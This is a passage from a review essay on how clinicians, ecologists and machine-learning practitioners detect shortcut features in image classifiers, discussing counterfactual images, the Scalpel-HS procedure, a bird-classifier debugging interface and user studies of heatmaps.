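The review panel included machine-learning engineers, social scientists, specialists in how people use technology and one clinician for each kind of image. An ophthalmologist reviewed both sets of eye images, and a cardiothoracic radiologist reviewed the chest X-rays. Six of the paper's authors took part, all of them current or former Google employees or paid consultants to the company. The clinicians first suggested what each feature was, then the whole panel discussed why it might help predict the class.

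Some features were already familiar. For cataract, StylEx showed the spoke-like opacities that ophthalmologists look for, and for abnormal X-rays it showed an enlarged heart. These results suggest that the method can find genuine evidence. Others needed more explanation:

| Output | Feature that affected it | The panel's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Low haemoglobin | Thicker eyeliner raised it | Both eyeliner and low haemoglobin are related to sex and age |
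| Poorly controlled blood sugar | A paler eyelid margin raised it | Perhaps a gland disease that is more common with diabetes |
| Poorly controlled blood sugar | A thicker pale ring around the cornea lowered it | The clinic sent its sickest patients elsewhere, so the older patients who stayed were healthier |
| Male sex | More visible vessels behind the retina raised it | Perhaps short-sightedness or pigmentation differed between the men and women in the dataset |
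| Abnormal chest X-ray | A change in exposure affected it | Portable machines, which doctors use for sicker patients, give more variable exposure |
| Black patient | More conspicuous bones raised it | Perhaps bone density, but not necessarily for biological reasons |

The paper is inconsistent about which X-rays the classifier treated as more abnormal. In one place it says darker, over-exposed ones, and in others it says under-exposed ones. A test of the finding should include both.

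Lang and colleagues say that their approach revealed associations that technical or clinical experts alone would probably have missed. They make this claim about the approach as a whole, but it best fits the examples that the panel attributed to social factors or to how people collected the images, such as eyeliner, exposure and conspicuous bones. The panel noted that diet, environment or unequal treatment could affect bone density, and warned against treating the difference as a biological fact about race. A radiologist might have named the feature without raising these possibilities. However, the researchers did not give the same images to a group of clinicians or engineers alone, so they did not measure what such a group would miss.

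Some of the features also came from weak classifiers. The researchers planned to use only classifiers with an AUC of about 0.8 or more, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but the blood sugar and smoking classifiers reached only 0.702 and 0.708. The pale eyelid margin, which they present as a possible new sign of diabetes, came from the blood sugar classifier. The evidence a weak classifier uses is still worth checking, but it is not a reliable basis for a medical discovery.

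### Naming a feature and explaining it

The dermatologists named features, while the panel also tried to explain why those features predicted the class. Names are easier to check, because two people can look at the same pair of images and see whether one shows more eyeliner. But experts may need an explanation to decide whether a feature is a shortcut. The ring around the cornea is a real sign of ageing, and an ophthalmologist shown only the pictures might accept it. Only someone who knew that the clinic referred its sickest patients elsewhere would suspect that the association would disappear in another clinic.

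Experts can also come up with explanations too easily. The panel saw that a higher collarbone on a chest X-ray lowered the output for "Black". Collarbones appear higher on X-rays from portable machines, which hospitals use for patients in bed. Black patients in the United States are more likely to be in hospital, so the panel would have expected the opposite effect. They suggested that this dataset might be unusual, because it had a higher proportion of White patients among the portable X-rays than among the others. That may be right, but the panel adjusted its explanation after seeing the result, so the explanation needs a separate test. For instance, the researchers could balance the two kinds of X-ray, retrain the classifier and see whether the collarbone still affects the output.

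The dermatologists worked separately, so they could not influence each other while they wrote their notes, and another team could repeat the procedure and compare the counts. A panel discusses the images and produces one agreed account, so readers can't tell how many members would have seen the feature on their own. But a panel can combine knowledge that no one member has. For example, an engineer may know how the exposure setting works, and a radiologist may know which patients get portable X-rays.

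A developer could combine the two by having several clinicians describe the images separately, then asking a mixed panel to explain the most common descriptions. This would also save the panel from spending time on a feature that only one person saw once.

Neither design helps much when experts can see a change but cannot describe it. Lang and colleagues found such cases even when they used animations. DeGrave discusses evidence that classifiers may use features that people find hard to recognise at all. For example, classifiers can predict a patient's race from X-rays, which physicians are not known to do, and researchers have not found a clear basis for these predictions. People may be able to learn to see some of these features, but others may be too faint for the human eye.

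### Changes that come from the generator

The main objection to counterfactual images is that they use one neural network to explain another. If the background skin turns darker in the malignant version, the classifier may have responded to the skin, or the generator may have learned from its training images that dark lesions and dark skin go together and cannot easily produce one without the other. The dermatologists would record both changes, even if only the lesion affected the output.

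A generator can also miss evidence that the classifier uses. If a bird classifier uses both the barred back and the cactus, removing the cactus may be enough to change the output. The generator would then leave the back unchanged, and the ornithologist would conclude that only the cactus mattered.

DeGrave and colleagues compared the two altered versions with each other, which cancels only the distortions that appear in both. They also retrained some generators from scratch and found that the same features differed between the benign and malignant versions. These differences are therefore less likely to come from a random quirk of one training run, but all the generators had the same design and could share the same flaws. The colour test is better evidence because it did not use a generator, but it covered only colour.

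In *Development and validation of an AI algorithm to generate realistic and meaningful counterfactuals for retinal imaging based on diffusion models*, ophthalmologists could hardly distinguish generated images from real ones. Such realism makes the images easier for experts to work with, but it does not answer the objection, because a convincing picture may still contain changes that the classifier ignores. *RoentMod* (2025), which presents a tool for editing chest X-rays, finds problems even with the realism of earlier work. It criticises that work for hallucinations, meaning details that the generator invented, and for not having radiologists evaluate the images.

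Another kind of generator changes a variable that the user chooses, such as the view from which an X-ray was taken. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) describes one. It can test for a shortcut that someone already suspects, but its results depend on strong assumptions, and real data probably violate at least one of them.

### Counterfactual images without a generator

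In September, Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026) proposed a method that works without the generator, in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*. It takes an image that the classifier labels healthy and alters it, using only material from other images, until the classifier labels it diseased.

First, for each image that the classifier calls diseased, a tool called ReX covers many combinations of parts to find a small set of pixels that is enough to produce that output. In the variant that worked best, removing these pixels must also change the output. Software then finds the diseased image most similar to the healthy one and looks up its important pixels. It places a rectangle on the healthy image, centred where those pixels were, and moves the values inside it step by step towards the values of those pixels until the output changes. If it runs out of steps first,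 it tries a larger rectangle. An optional last step softens the edges.

The researchers tested the method on 560 brain scans and 277 images of skin lesions that the classifiers had labelled negative, some of them incorrectly. They compared it with two other generators. Mertes, Huber and colleagues (2022) designed the first, GANterfactual, to explain medical classifiers to non-experts. The second, MoPaDi, is a diffusion model, a newer type of image generator.

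A counterfactual image counted as successful if it changed the output and stayed within a set distance of the original. At close distances, the new method did best, with success rates of 85% on brain scans and 67% on skin lesions. These rates are hard to compare because the researchers allowed larger changes to the skin images. The limit was 0.48 for skin lesions and 0.25 for brain scans on LPIPS, a scale that approximates how different two images look to people. At larger distances, both generators succeeded more often than the new method on skin lesions.

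GANterfactual changed the output for most images but often replaced much of the picture. By one simple measure of pixel differences, every altered brain scan differed more from its original than 99% of pairs of scans in the dataset differed from each other. Its altered images were also much more alike than the originals were, possibly because it had learned one pattern that changed the output for almost any image. An expert who read 100 of them might describe the same change each time and take it for the classifier's main evidence.

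This is good evidence that the objection applies to some generators. But Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that the classifier's shortcuts may have contributed, because a generator tends to converge on one pattern if that is enough for the classifier. They also used GANterfactual with its default settings, while DeGrave and colleagues used a different generator, so the result does not show that the dermatologists were misled.

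The new method, too, requires people to choose the shape of the patch, how to measure similarity and what colour ReX uses to cover part of an image. It can only use pixel values from the diseased images it has, so it may miss evidence that is rare in them. Since it looks for a small change that is enough, it may also leave out other evidence the classifier uses.

It is also unclear whether experts could name the changes. A slightly brighter patch on a brain scan shows that a change there can fool the classifier, but a radiologist may not be able to say what the patch represents. Kelly and colleagues have not yet tested whether clinicians find the images useful for audits, but say they plan to.

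### Review by ecologists

Realistic images may be more valuable in ecology, where experts have to judge whole scenes. *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) describes edits to aerial photographs of harbour seals in Glacier Bay, Alaska. The software replaces part of a photograph with something that fits the scene, then checks whether the model still finds the seals. The paper argues that experts can compare such images side by side and judge their ecological content, whereas obvious damage, such as a grey rectangle, would distract them. Because the edits take a lot of computing, the paper recommends them for validation and for investigating failures. The study covers only one species in one place.

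Bent, Houliston and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Biodiversity Monitoring and Ecological Image Analysis*, recommend that ecologists review dataset-level explanations whenever possible. They suggest comparing explanations across habitats, seasons, cameras and lighting, and counting how often masking the animal or replacing the background changes an output. Ecologists can then judge whether the important features belong to the animal or to something else, such as shadows, boat wakes or the edge of the picture.

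Splitting the woodpecker results by habitat could reveal a difference that a single average would hide. If replacing the background changes 35% of outputs for desert photographs and 3% for forest ones, an ornithologist knows to look at desert plants.

In Bent and colleagues' two examples, one model finds harbour seals in aerial images and the other outlines body parts of whales and dolphins. As in the seal study, neither model is a classifier. The paper is mainly guidance, so it gives good reasons to involve ecologists but doesn't measure how accurately they read the explanations.

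### Evidence that never appears

In all these reviews, experts start from what the explanation shows. If a classifier ignores blue-white veils, nothing leads the generator to add or remove one, so a dermatologist comparing the two versions of an image has no change in the veil to record. DeGrave and colleagues compared the ten most prominent features from the counterfactual images with the medical literature, but a sign of melanoma that all five classifiers ignored would not have been among those ten.

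On dermoscopic images, atypical pigment networks influenced three of the five classifiers but did not stand out for ModelDerm and SIIM-ISIC. Those two may still use the networks. The generators may have changed the output more easily through other features, the dermatologists may have overlooked a subtle change, or atypical networks may be rare among the 100 dermoscopic images.

A dermatologist's requirement list would probably include pigment networks, which would prompt someone to test for them directly.

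## Comparing what people expect with what the explanations show

A requirement list and a review of explanations have different gaps, and comparing the two accounts can reveal both. In *What Should You Know?*, Sharifi Noorian, Qiu and colleagues (2022) proposed a procedure for doing this, called Scalpel-HS. They designed it for confident errors, which are wrong outputs that a classifier gives with high confidence. It has five steps:

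1. Software lists the objects it detects in each image and makes a heatmap of the classifier's output.
2. Software selects a limited number of representative images.
3. One group of people marks what the classifier should use in those images.
4. Another group names what the heatmaps highlight.
5. Software combines the two accounts and looks for similar errors among the other images.

The researchers tried it on classifiers of nine kinds of room, including kitchens, bedrooms and conference rooms. Crowd workers did both human tasks.

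### Choosing which images people see

The software turns each image $i$ into a vector $f_i$, which combines how the image looks with the names of the objects detected in it. The distance between two images depends on the angle between their vectors:

$$\mathrm{dist}(f_i,f_j) = 1-\frac{f_i^{T}f_j}{\|f_i\|\,\|f_j\|}$$

If people have time for $B$ images, the software looks for the $B$ images that are, in total, closest to all the others:

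$$\min \sum_{i}\sum_{j}\mathrm{dist}(f_i,f_j)\,X_{ij}\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_j X_{ij}=1,\quad X_{ij}\le Y_j,\quad \sum_j Y_j=B$$

Here $Y_j$ is 1 if the software selects image $j$ and 0 otherwise, and $X_{ij}$ is 1 if image $j$ represents image $i$. The three conditions mean that every image has exactly one representative, that only selected images can be representatives, and that the software selects $B$ images.

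Suppose there are three desert photographs (A, B and C) and two forest ones (D and E), and people can view only two of the five. A and C are each 0.1 from B and 0.2 from each other, D and E are 0.1 apart, and every desert photograph is 0.8 from every forest one. Selecting B and D gives a total distance of 0.3, because A, C and E are each 0.1 from the nearest selected photograph. Selecting A and B gives 1.7, because C is 0.1 from B, but D and E are each 0.8 from the nearest selected photograph.

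With thousands of images, there are too many possible selections to check every one, so the software uses a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the best selections found so far. In the researchers' tests, this led to much higher precision in finding errors than random sampling or two other ways of grouping images.

However, the objective favours large groups. If ten photographs with a watermark are each 0.2 from the nearest selected image, giving them their own representative reduces the total distance by at most 2. Splitting a group of 100 desert photographs reduces it by 3 if each ends up 0.03 closer to its representative. Reviewers might therefore never see the watermark.

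### Two tasks for two groups

The first group saw each image with the prepared candidates, which included objects such as "oven" and relations such as "chair at table". They marked any wrong candidates, then rated how relevant each of the others was for recognising the room, from 1 (not relevant at all) to 20 (highly relevant). They could add a missing object by typing its name and drawing a box around it. Finally, they ticked the smallest set of items sufficient to identify the room.

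The second group saw the heatmaps. They drew boxes around the highlighted objects, named them, and added their attributes, such as colour, and any relations between them. They then rated each item's relevance on the same scale.

One group said what the classifier should use and a separate group described what its heatmaps showed, so the first group could not fit its answers to the heatmaps. The first group did see the selected images, whereas an expert who writes a list from memory may think of evidence that those images don't contain. Using separate groups can also produce false mismatches, such as when one group writes "couch" and the other writes "sofa" for the same object.

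Ratings help rank the mismatches. If people rate an oven at 19 and a wine glass at 6, a classifier that ignores the oven has a more serious problem than one that ignores the wine glass. An average rating, like the counts of the dermatologists' notes, can hide disagreement, so the individual ratings are also worth checking.

### A kitchen classified as a conference room

In Sharifi Noorian and colleagues' main example, a classifier labels a kitchen as a conference room. It should have used the kitchen's microwave, oven, counter and sink, but the heatmap highlights a chair and the ceiling. The ratings below are invented.

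| Object | Relevance to "kitchen" | Highlighted | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oven | 19 | No | Missing |
| Microwave | 17 | No | Missing |
| Counter | 13 | No | Missing |
| Sink | 12 | No | Missing |
| Chair | 4 | Yes | Misleading |
| Ceiling | 2 | Yes | Misleading |

Scalpel-HS records each finding as a triple containing the true class, the concept and the wrong output. ⟨kitchen, −oven, conference room⟩ means that the classifier mistook a kitchen for a conference room because it missed the oven, and ⟨kitchen, +chair, conference room⟩ means that the chair misled it. Someone who saw only the heatmap would notice the chair and the ceiling but might not think about the oven.

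The software then flags other images with the same representative as possibly sharing the problem, if the classifier's confidence for them is above a threshold. This saves people a lot of work, but if they describe the representative wrongly, the software may apply that description to the whole group.

The term "missing" can also mislead readers. In another of the researchers' examples, the classifier labels a living room with a sofa as a dorm room. The sofa is missing as evidence for "living room", but the researchers note that it is also misleading evidence for "dorm room". The classifier may therefore respond strongly to the sofa but link it to the wrong class. An engineer who read only ⟨living room, −sofa, dorm room⟩ might conclude that the classifier ignores sofas. Erasing the sofa from the image would help to show whether the classifier ignores it or links it to the wrong class.

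### The claimed 31% gain

The researchers tested whether Scalpel-HS could recover known faults, which they created by choosing the training images. To create some of the misleading concepts, they kept a concept in only one class, such as people in kindergartens. To create missing concepts, they removed a concept from one class, such as ovens from kitchens. They introduced nine faults in all and trained two kinds of network, ResNet and DenseNet. The test images came from two collections, Places and MIT67.

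The 31% gain is over UUB, an earlier method for finding confident errors. UUB groups similar images and obtains correct labels for selected ones to identify which groups are worth checking. The researchers compared the methods by F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged images that were confident errors) and recall (the share of confident errors that were flagged).

| Concept | Network | Images | UUB | Scalpel-HS | Relative gain |
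|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading | ResNet | Places | 0.472 | 0.648 | 37% |
| Misleading | ResNet | MIT67 | 0.509 | 0.616 | 21% |
| Misleading | DenseNet | Places | 0.480 | 0.787 | 64% |
| Misleading | DenseNet | MIT67 | 0.402 | 0.620 | 54% |
| Missing | ResNet | Places | 0.589 | 0.604 | 3% |
| Missing | ResNet | MIT67 | 0.422 | 0.522 | 24% |
| Missing | DenseNet | Places | 0.597 | 0.624 | 5% |
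| Missing | DenseNet | MIT67 | 0.340 | 0.480 | 41% |

The eight relative gains average 31%, which matches the claim. In absolute terms, the average F1 rose from about 0.48 to 0.61. The paper's results contain two exceptions to its claim that Scalpel-HS was best on every measure in every setting. For missing concepts with ResNet, UUB had higher recall on Places (0.634 against 0.525), and a simple method for finding unusual images had slightly higher precision on MIT67 (0.663 against 0.653).

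The 31% also reflects differences in how UUB represents and selects images, so it does not measure the benefit of comparing two accounts alone. Removing one human task at a time is a better test. With 300 images reviewed, the full procedure improved precision by 26% and recall by 10% over a version with no human tasks, but it improved both by just 5% over a version in which people only named and rated what the heatmaps highlighted.

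One likely reason for the small difference is that the heatmap task already asked people how relevant each highlighted object was. Someone who rates a chair 4 is saying that the classifier should not rely on it. Asking people separately what evidence they expect mainly adds expected objects that the heatmap missed. The researchers found this especially useful for precision when people reviewed few images, so it may help more in a hospital where a radiologist has only a few hours for the task.

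Scalpel-HS was also much better at identifying some faults than others. With ResNet on Places, it correctly identified all 98 errors involving sofas in living rooms, with no false alarms. For conference rooms with a woman at a table, its F1 was only 0.13 on Places and 0.08 on MIT67. It found some faults the researchers had not planted, such as a hospital room labelled "bathroom" because of a sink and a counter.

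### From rooms to X-rays

Most adults know what belongs in a kitchen, so crowd workers were a reasonable choice. In *From Recognition to Understanding*, Sharifi Noorian (2025) describes reliability as critical in medical imaging, but checking medical images would require medical specialists. The researchers recruited 300 workers for each task and paid each worker $1.15, an average of $10.25 an hour. This implies about seven minutes per worker, or 67 hours for both tasks. A hospital might struggle to get 67 hours from its dermatologists, who would probably need longer for a difficult lesion than a crowd worker needs for a kitchen.

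The software that prepared the candidates was also often wrong, with an accuracy of 33% for objects and 59% for relations in earlier tests. People could correct the list, but they could also overlook errors or missing objects. For skin lesions, a developer would first need software that recognises pigment networks and blue-white veils. Otherwise, the dermatologist would have to type most of the list herself.

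Heatmaps give limited information about what a classifier has learned. They don't show which property of a highlighted chair mattered, and an object that isn't highlighted may still matter. The oven might have raised the score for "kitchen", but not enough for the classifier to choose that label, and a heatmap of the evidence for "conference room" might not show this. Each triple is therefore a hypothesis to test on the classifier.

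Scalpel-HS looks only for errors, so it would skip correct outputs that depend on a shortcut, such as those for the 90 woodpeckers photographed with a cactus.

### An interface for finding faults in a bird classifier

Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2022), in *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification*, included both kinds of case in a classifier of ten bird species. They chose images that gave the classifier four kinds of fault, then tested an explanation interface with 18 machine-learning practitioners, none of whom had expertise in birds.

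| Feature the classifier learned | Correct outputs for the wrong reason | Wrong outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant | Water for hooded mergansers | Cactus for gila woodpeckers, when the cactus is absent |
| Relevant but incomplete | Green for monk parakeets | Red for pine grosbeaks, when the bird is a yellow female |

All the gila woodpeckers in the training images appeared with a cactus, and no other species did. Some of the woodpeckers in the test images had no cactus, so relying on the cactus could cause visible errors. But hooded mergansers appeared with water in both sets, so test accuracy could not reveal a reliance on water.

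The interface offered nine functions:

- accuracy for each species, and which species the classifier confused
- browsing and comparing the images
- heatmaps and named features for one image
- features that the classifier relied on across many images
- comparisons between images or species
- rankings of features, for example by how often they accompanied wrong outputs
- "what if" questions, such as what the classifier outputs when there is no cactus
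- searches for explanations that mention a chosen feature
- a list of relevant and irrelevant features for each species

The dataset-level explanations came from SECA, which links names for highlighted regions to the classifier's outputs. The "what if" function searched existing images instead of editing them. A practitioner could compare outputs for photographs with and without a cactus, but those photographs might also differ in lighting or the bird's pose.

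Each practitioner spent an hour on the task and explained aloud what they were doing. The researchers gave one point for identifying a fault and a suitable correction, and half a point for the fault alone. Two-thirds of the practitioners identified faults. The average score was 3.5, and some experienced practitioners scored up to 7.

The practitioners achieved these scores with some help from the researchers, who first let them explore freely, then discussed four particular failures with them. The practitioners did not think to look for correct outputs based on bad evidence until the researchers prompted them, although some noticed such cases by chance while investigating errors. The researchers also left three experienced practitioners out of the plotted results. These three found fewer than two faults, partly because they didn't want to look for faults in the features. It is unclear whether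 the average of 3.5 includes them.

Experience with image models made a large difference. Inexperienced participants who found at most one fault did not know where to start or what corrections to consider. These participants knew machine learning, so an ornithologist who doesn't might find the interface even harder to use without guidance.

### The disputed list of bird knowledge

Practitioners disagreed about the list of relevant and irrelevant features when Balayn and colleagues were designing the interface. Some relied on their own understanding of the subject. Others thought people should learn about the domain before looking at the model.

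In the test, 17 of the 18 participants used the list, and it helped them form and check suspicions. One experienced practitioner used it when the heatmaps were on the bird but the output was still wrong, to ask whether the classifier was relying on the right parts of the bird.

People did not always consult the list. Two practitioners worked out that the classifier ignored body colour, which separates gila woodpeckers from hairy woodpeckers. They never opened the list for pine grosbeaks and American goldfinches, so they missed the hint that male and female grosbeaks differ in colour. An ornithologist would probably have recognised a female grosbeak at once.

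Several practitioners wanted software to compare the explanations with the list and show only the likely faults. The researchers opposed fully automating this because relevance can be ambiguous. In their example, software would have to mark a cactus as either acceptable or forbidden evidence for a gila woodpecker, and could not attach conditions. The researchers also feared that people would trust the comparison without asking how it worked.

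Software could still sort the features by whether they are on the list of expected ones, and an expert could then judge the ambiguous cases. This would spare her from reviewing hundreds of features.

### Errors from confirmation bias

People tend to notice evidence that fits what they already believe, a tendency called confirmation bias. One practitioner saw a few images and concluded that the bird classifier relied too much on colour for most species. The practitioner then looked at other species and took them as confirmation, without working out which colours caused problems for which birds or looking for other faults.

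Others assumed that the highlighted features must be relevant if the output was correct, and dismissed the features behind wrong outputs. This reasoning fails when the classifier uses a cactus as evidence of a gila woodpecker, because the output is correct if the bird is also in the image. A warning from the researchers made people reconsider.

Some practitioners formed a theory from very few images and proposed a correction without checking it. They said dataset-level explanations could have prevented this, but those explanations also caused errors when people focused on a striking feature that occurred in only a few images. Only two of the 18 asked how the heatmaps had been made. Only four questioned whether the dataset-level explanations were faithful, or whether the name of a highlighted region described what the classifier used.

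A second reader who saw the images separately could catch some of these errors. It would also help to write down, before checking a theory, what result would count against it. For example, if an expert thinks the classifier relies on cacti to recognise gila woodpeckers, she should look for photographs where it recognises the bird without a cactus, as well as for ones that fit the theory.

### When practitioners consult domain experts

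In *Faulty or Ready?*, Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2023) interviewed 18 people from 17 organisations to learn how practitioners handle failures in their own work. The interviewees may have been the same people whose interviews informed the design of the bird interface, so the two studies might not be independent. Given some example images and results, each interviewee described how they would check an imaginary classifier that identifies rooms for blind people.

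Most of the 18 participants started with accuracy. Seventeen discussed the features the classifier had learned, but often as something to check later. A few never checked them, because they thought irrelevant features were acceptable if the classifier gave correct outputs on new, representative images. One said, "If something hits 99.9% accuracy, I don't look at the saliency maps anymore." Someone who worked this way would probably never find that a classifier used water to recognise mergansers.

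Only three practitioners tested their theories by finding or editing images. The others usually changed something, retrained the classifier and checked whether it improved. Apart from heatmaps, they used hardly any of the explanation methods from research, mostly because they did not know about them.

They consulted domain experts, when they could reach them, for several purposes:

- to understand the task and its likely pitfalls
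- to learn which features the classifier should use, and judge the ones it did use
- to settle ambiguous labels
- to decide which mistakes were acceptable and whether the classifier was ready

One of the practitioners' main problems was getting access to experts. Balayn and colleagues recommend tools that let experts contribute remotely and at different times from the developers, and a common language for describing relevant features.

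Most practitioners also used heatmaps to explain a classifier's performance to other people. One described meetings where developers show specialists, such as doctors, that the model "understood the class". This is a risky way to involve experts, who should be looking for faults, because a developer who wants approval may choose convincing heatmaps to show them.

### Three ways to divide the work

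A developer can work alone from an expert's list, an expert can use the explanation tool alone, or the two can examine the results together. Suppose they need to check ten bird species. The radiologist who wrote the list for XpertXAI took about 20 minutes for six classes, so an ornithologist working at the same pace would need about 33 minutes for ten. The other times below are invented. An expert working alone views 20 photographs per species at two minutes each. If the two work together, the expert writes the list and then spends five minutes with the developer on each of 15 mismatches.

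| Arrangement | Expert's time | What may be lost |
|---|---|---|
| Developer works from the list | 33 minutes | Conditions and exceptions that the expert did not write down |
| Expert uses the tool alone | 6 hours 40 minutes | The limits of the explanations, and how people collected the images |
| Both work together | 1 hour 48 minutes | Features that the developer wrongly counted as matches |

Working from a list takes the least effort from the expert, but the developer has to recognise the listed features in the images. If the list includes head markings and the heatmap highlights the head, he may record a match even if the classifier is responding to the shape of the bill. He also can't tell whether a feature missing from the list is a shortcut or an omission. This can go wrong, as in the bird study, where the practitioners had the necessary information about grosbeaks but some never looked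 it up.

An ornithologist would recognise the yellow grosbeak as a female without looking it up. Several practitioners said that the dataset-level explanations would have been easier to use if they had known more about birds. But the ornithologist may not know that a heatmap doesn't show whether the classifier used colour or shape, or that a feature in three photographs proves little. Even among the machine-learning practitioners, most did not raise these doubts.

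*Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) reduces the expert's job to accepting or discarding counterfactual versions of images, each shown next to its original. This requires no knowledge of confusion tables or feature scores. However, most of the experiments replace the person with an "oracle teacher", a network trained on data without the shortcut, so those experiments cannot show how well an ornithologist would decide.

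The same study includes an automatic check that resembles working from a list. It uses a map that marks relevant pixels as 1 and all others as −1. For each altered image, software multiplies the size of the change at each pixel by that pixel's value on the map and adds up the results. If the changes total 2 on the bird and 6 on the cactus, the result is 2 − 6 = −4, so most of the change is outside the relevant region. The check needs no expert once someone has drawn the map, but it would miss a classifier that used the wrong feature within the bird.

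In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025), computer science graduate students marked concepts as shortcuts in six sessions, each covering two datasets and two kinds of model. The study therefore tests whether people like the developer can judge concepts without an expert. Students can probably recognise an irrelevant background in everyday photographs, but they may not be able to judge brown spots around a mole.

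Working together should lose less information because each person can question the other. The ornithologist can explain that cacti are a weak clue in the desert, and the developer can say how many photographs contain cacti. The StylEx panel combined knowledge this way. However, two people have to find time to meet, and the expert may defer to the person who knows how the tool works.

For most audits, the joint arrangement looks like the best use of scarce expert time, provided the expert writes her list before the developer shows her any results. The developer can then prepare the mismatches and a random sample of the apparent matches. If 20 of 60 features seem to match her list, checking five of them adds 25 minutes and may reveal that a feature matched to "head markings" is really the bill.

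None of these studies compares all three arrangements with domain experts. A direct test could use the bird classifier, since the researchers know which faults they planted. They could assign ornithologists and developers at random to the three arrangements, then count the faults found, the false alarms and the minutes of expert time. Some groups should receive a version of the classifier without the planted faults, to see how often people report a problem because they expect one.

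## How reliably people spot wrong evidence in explanations

In some experiments on explanations, researchers plant a fault in a classifier, so they know the right answer and can count how many people find it. Other experiments use different tasks, and doing well at one task doesn't imply doing well at another.

| Task | Question for an ornithologist |
|---|---|
| Judging one prediction | Is this bird really a woodpecker? |
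| Predicting the classifier | What will the classifier output for this new photograph? |
| Finding a shortcut | Does the classifier rely on something it shouldn't? |

Suppose an ornithologist reviews the cactus classifier's outputs for the 200 bird photographs. She accepts the 180 correct outputs and corrects 16 of the 20 wrong ones, so 98% of the final labels are right. She could do this just by looking at the birds, without noticing that the classifier responds to cacti. Someone who had noticed this could predict all 200 outputs without knowing anything about birds.

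A hospital that wants to know whether its radiologists will catch wrong outputs needs experiments on single predictions. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) cites such work by Chu and others and by Shen and Huang, which casts doubt on whether heatmaps help people diagnose wrong outputs or do the task better. In a large later study, Nguyen and others found that heatmaps were no more effective than showing people the most similar training images. But a developer can't use these results to estimate how many people would find a shortcut in a dataset, because a person can judge a prediction correctly without knowing what the classifier relied on.

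### Predicting what the classifier will output

Schüßler's *User-Centred Evaluations in Computer Vision* describes an experiment that he, Alqaraawi and others published in 2020, which tested people on the second task. They recruited 64 crowd workers with a technical background, such as a degree in computing or engineering. The classifier listed the objects in an image, and participants predicted whether it would detect a cat or a horse in each of 14 new images. They received £8 plus £0.50 for every correct answer.

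For each new image, participants saw 12 similar training images and the classifier's predictions for them. Half the participants also saw heatmaps for those 12 images, but no one saw a heatmap for the new image, so participants had to work out a general pattern and apply it.

Participants with heatmaps predicted 60.7% of the outputs correctly, compared with 55.1% for those without (P = 0.045). Showing the classifier's numerical scores made no significant difference. The results also depended strongly on whether the classifier was right:

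| What the classifier did | Images | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Detected an animal that was there | 6 | 79.4% |
| Detected an animal that was not there | 4 | 46.9% |
| Missed an animal that was there | 4 | 36.7% |

Answering "yes, it will detect the animal" every time would have been right for 10 of the 14 images, or 71%, which is higher than the average score in either group. Participants had no reason to choose this strategy, because they didn't know the mix of images. They also expected the classifier to be right 67% of the time, but it was right for only 43% of these images. People who overrate a classifier this way are unlikely to look for its faults.

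The heatmaps did change which features participants thought the classifier responded to. With heatmaps, 84% of the features they wrote down were things a heatmap can point to, such as legs or an outline, compared with 55% without. The rest were general properties such as colour, background and image quality. This is a problem when checking a dataset, because the shortcut can be lighting or an overall tint, and heatmaps may make people less likely to consider those.

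Results for other kinds of explanation depend on what they are compared with. In a study by Mertes and colleagues, 118 people predicted whether a classifier would label a chest X-ray "pneumonia". Schüßler reports that those who could use a slider to turn the X-ray into a counterfactual image did significantly better than those who saw one of two kinds of heatmap. No group saw only example images. In Ramaswamy's study, 125 participants predicted a classifier's output about equally well with concept-based explanations and with plain examples, but took longer with concepts.

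### Choosing between two known candidates

People find a shortcut more easily when someone has already narrowed down the possibilities. In Kim and colleagues' test of heatmaps, for example, 50 crowd workers only had to work out whether a network relied more on the picture or on the caption written on it.

Each worker saw heatmaps from one network. For each of three classes and two heatmap methods, the worker looked at four images with their heatmaps and rated from 1 to 10 how important the picture and the caption were to the network. Workers correctly identified the more important one 52% of the time, barely above chance. In more than half of the conditions, their ratings for the picture and the caption either did not differ significantly or were higher for the wrong one.

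Workers were also about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right, so keeping only the confident answers would not have removed many of the errors. Whenever one of the two heatmap methods led workers to the right answer, the other did not, so workers using both would have had no way to tell which was right.

In this experiment, workers with no particular training used two heatmap methods and saw only four images per task. The results show that people can misread heatmaps even when they know which two features to compare. The task is harder for a reader who must first realize that the caption might be evidence.

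### Deciding whether a faulty classifier is ready

In 2020, Adebayo and colleagues had people play a more realistic role, as quality testers for a company that sells dog-breed classifiers. They recruited 54 people through a university mailing list, and more than 80% of them had some experience of machine learning. Participants saw four dogs at a time, with the classifier's outputs and heatmaps, and rated whether the classifier was ready for customers from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

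One classifier was sound and the others had various faults. To create a shortcut, the researchers gave each breed its own background in the training images, such as a canyon for beagles and snow for Great Pyrenees. They also trained a classifier on random labels. The participants' median ratings were:

| Classifier | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 4 | 4 | 3 |
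| Relies on the background | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained on random labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Participants clearly rejected the classifier with random labels, mainly because they could see it was naming the wrong breeds. The test images for the classifier with the shortcut also had the matching backgrounds, so its outputs probably looked correct and participants had to rely on the heatmaps. Most said the heatmap did not highlight what they expected, yet some still recommended the classifier.

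Testers' ratings depended heavily on the heatmap method. With SmoothGrad, testers gave the sound classifier an average rating of 3.77 and the one with the shortcut 1.98. With integrated gradients, they rated the faulty classifier slightly higher, at 3.05 against 2.81, so a company that used only this method would not have found the fault from the ratings.

The heatmaps may have contained enough information. In a separate test on a classifier of birds and dogs, the researchers compared heatmaps of images with misleading backgrounds to the expected heatmap of the background alone. For all 15 methods they tried, the similarity was between 0.78 and 0.98, where 1 means identical. A computer can therefore confirm that a heatmap points to the background, even though a person who looks at a similar heatmap may still approve the classifier.

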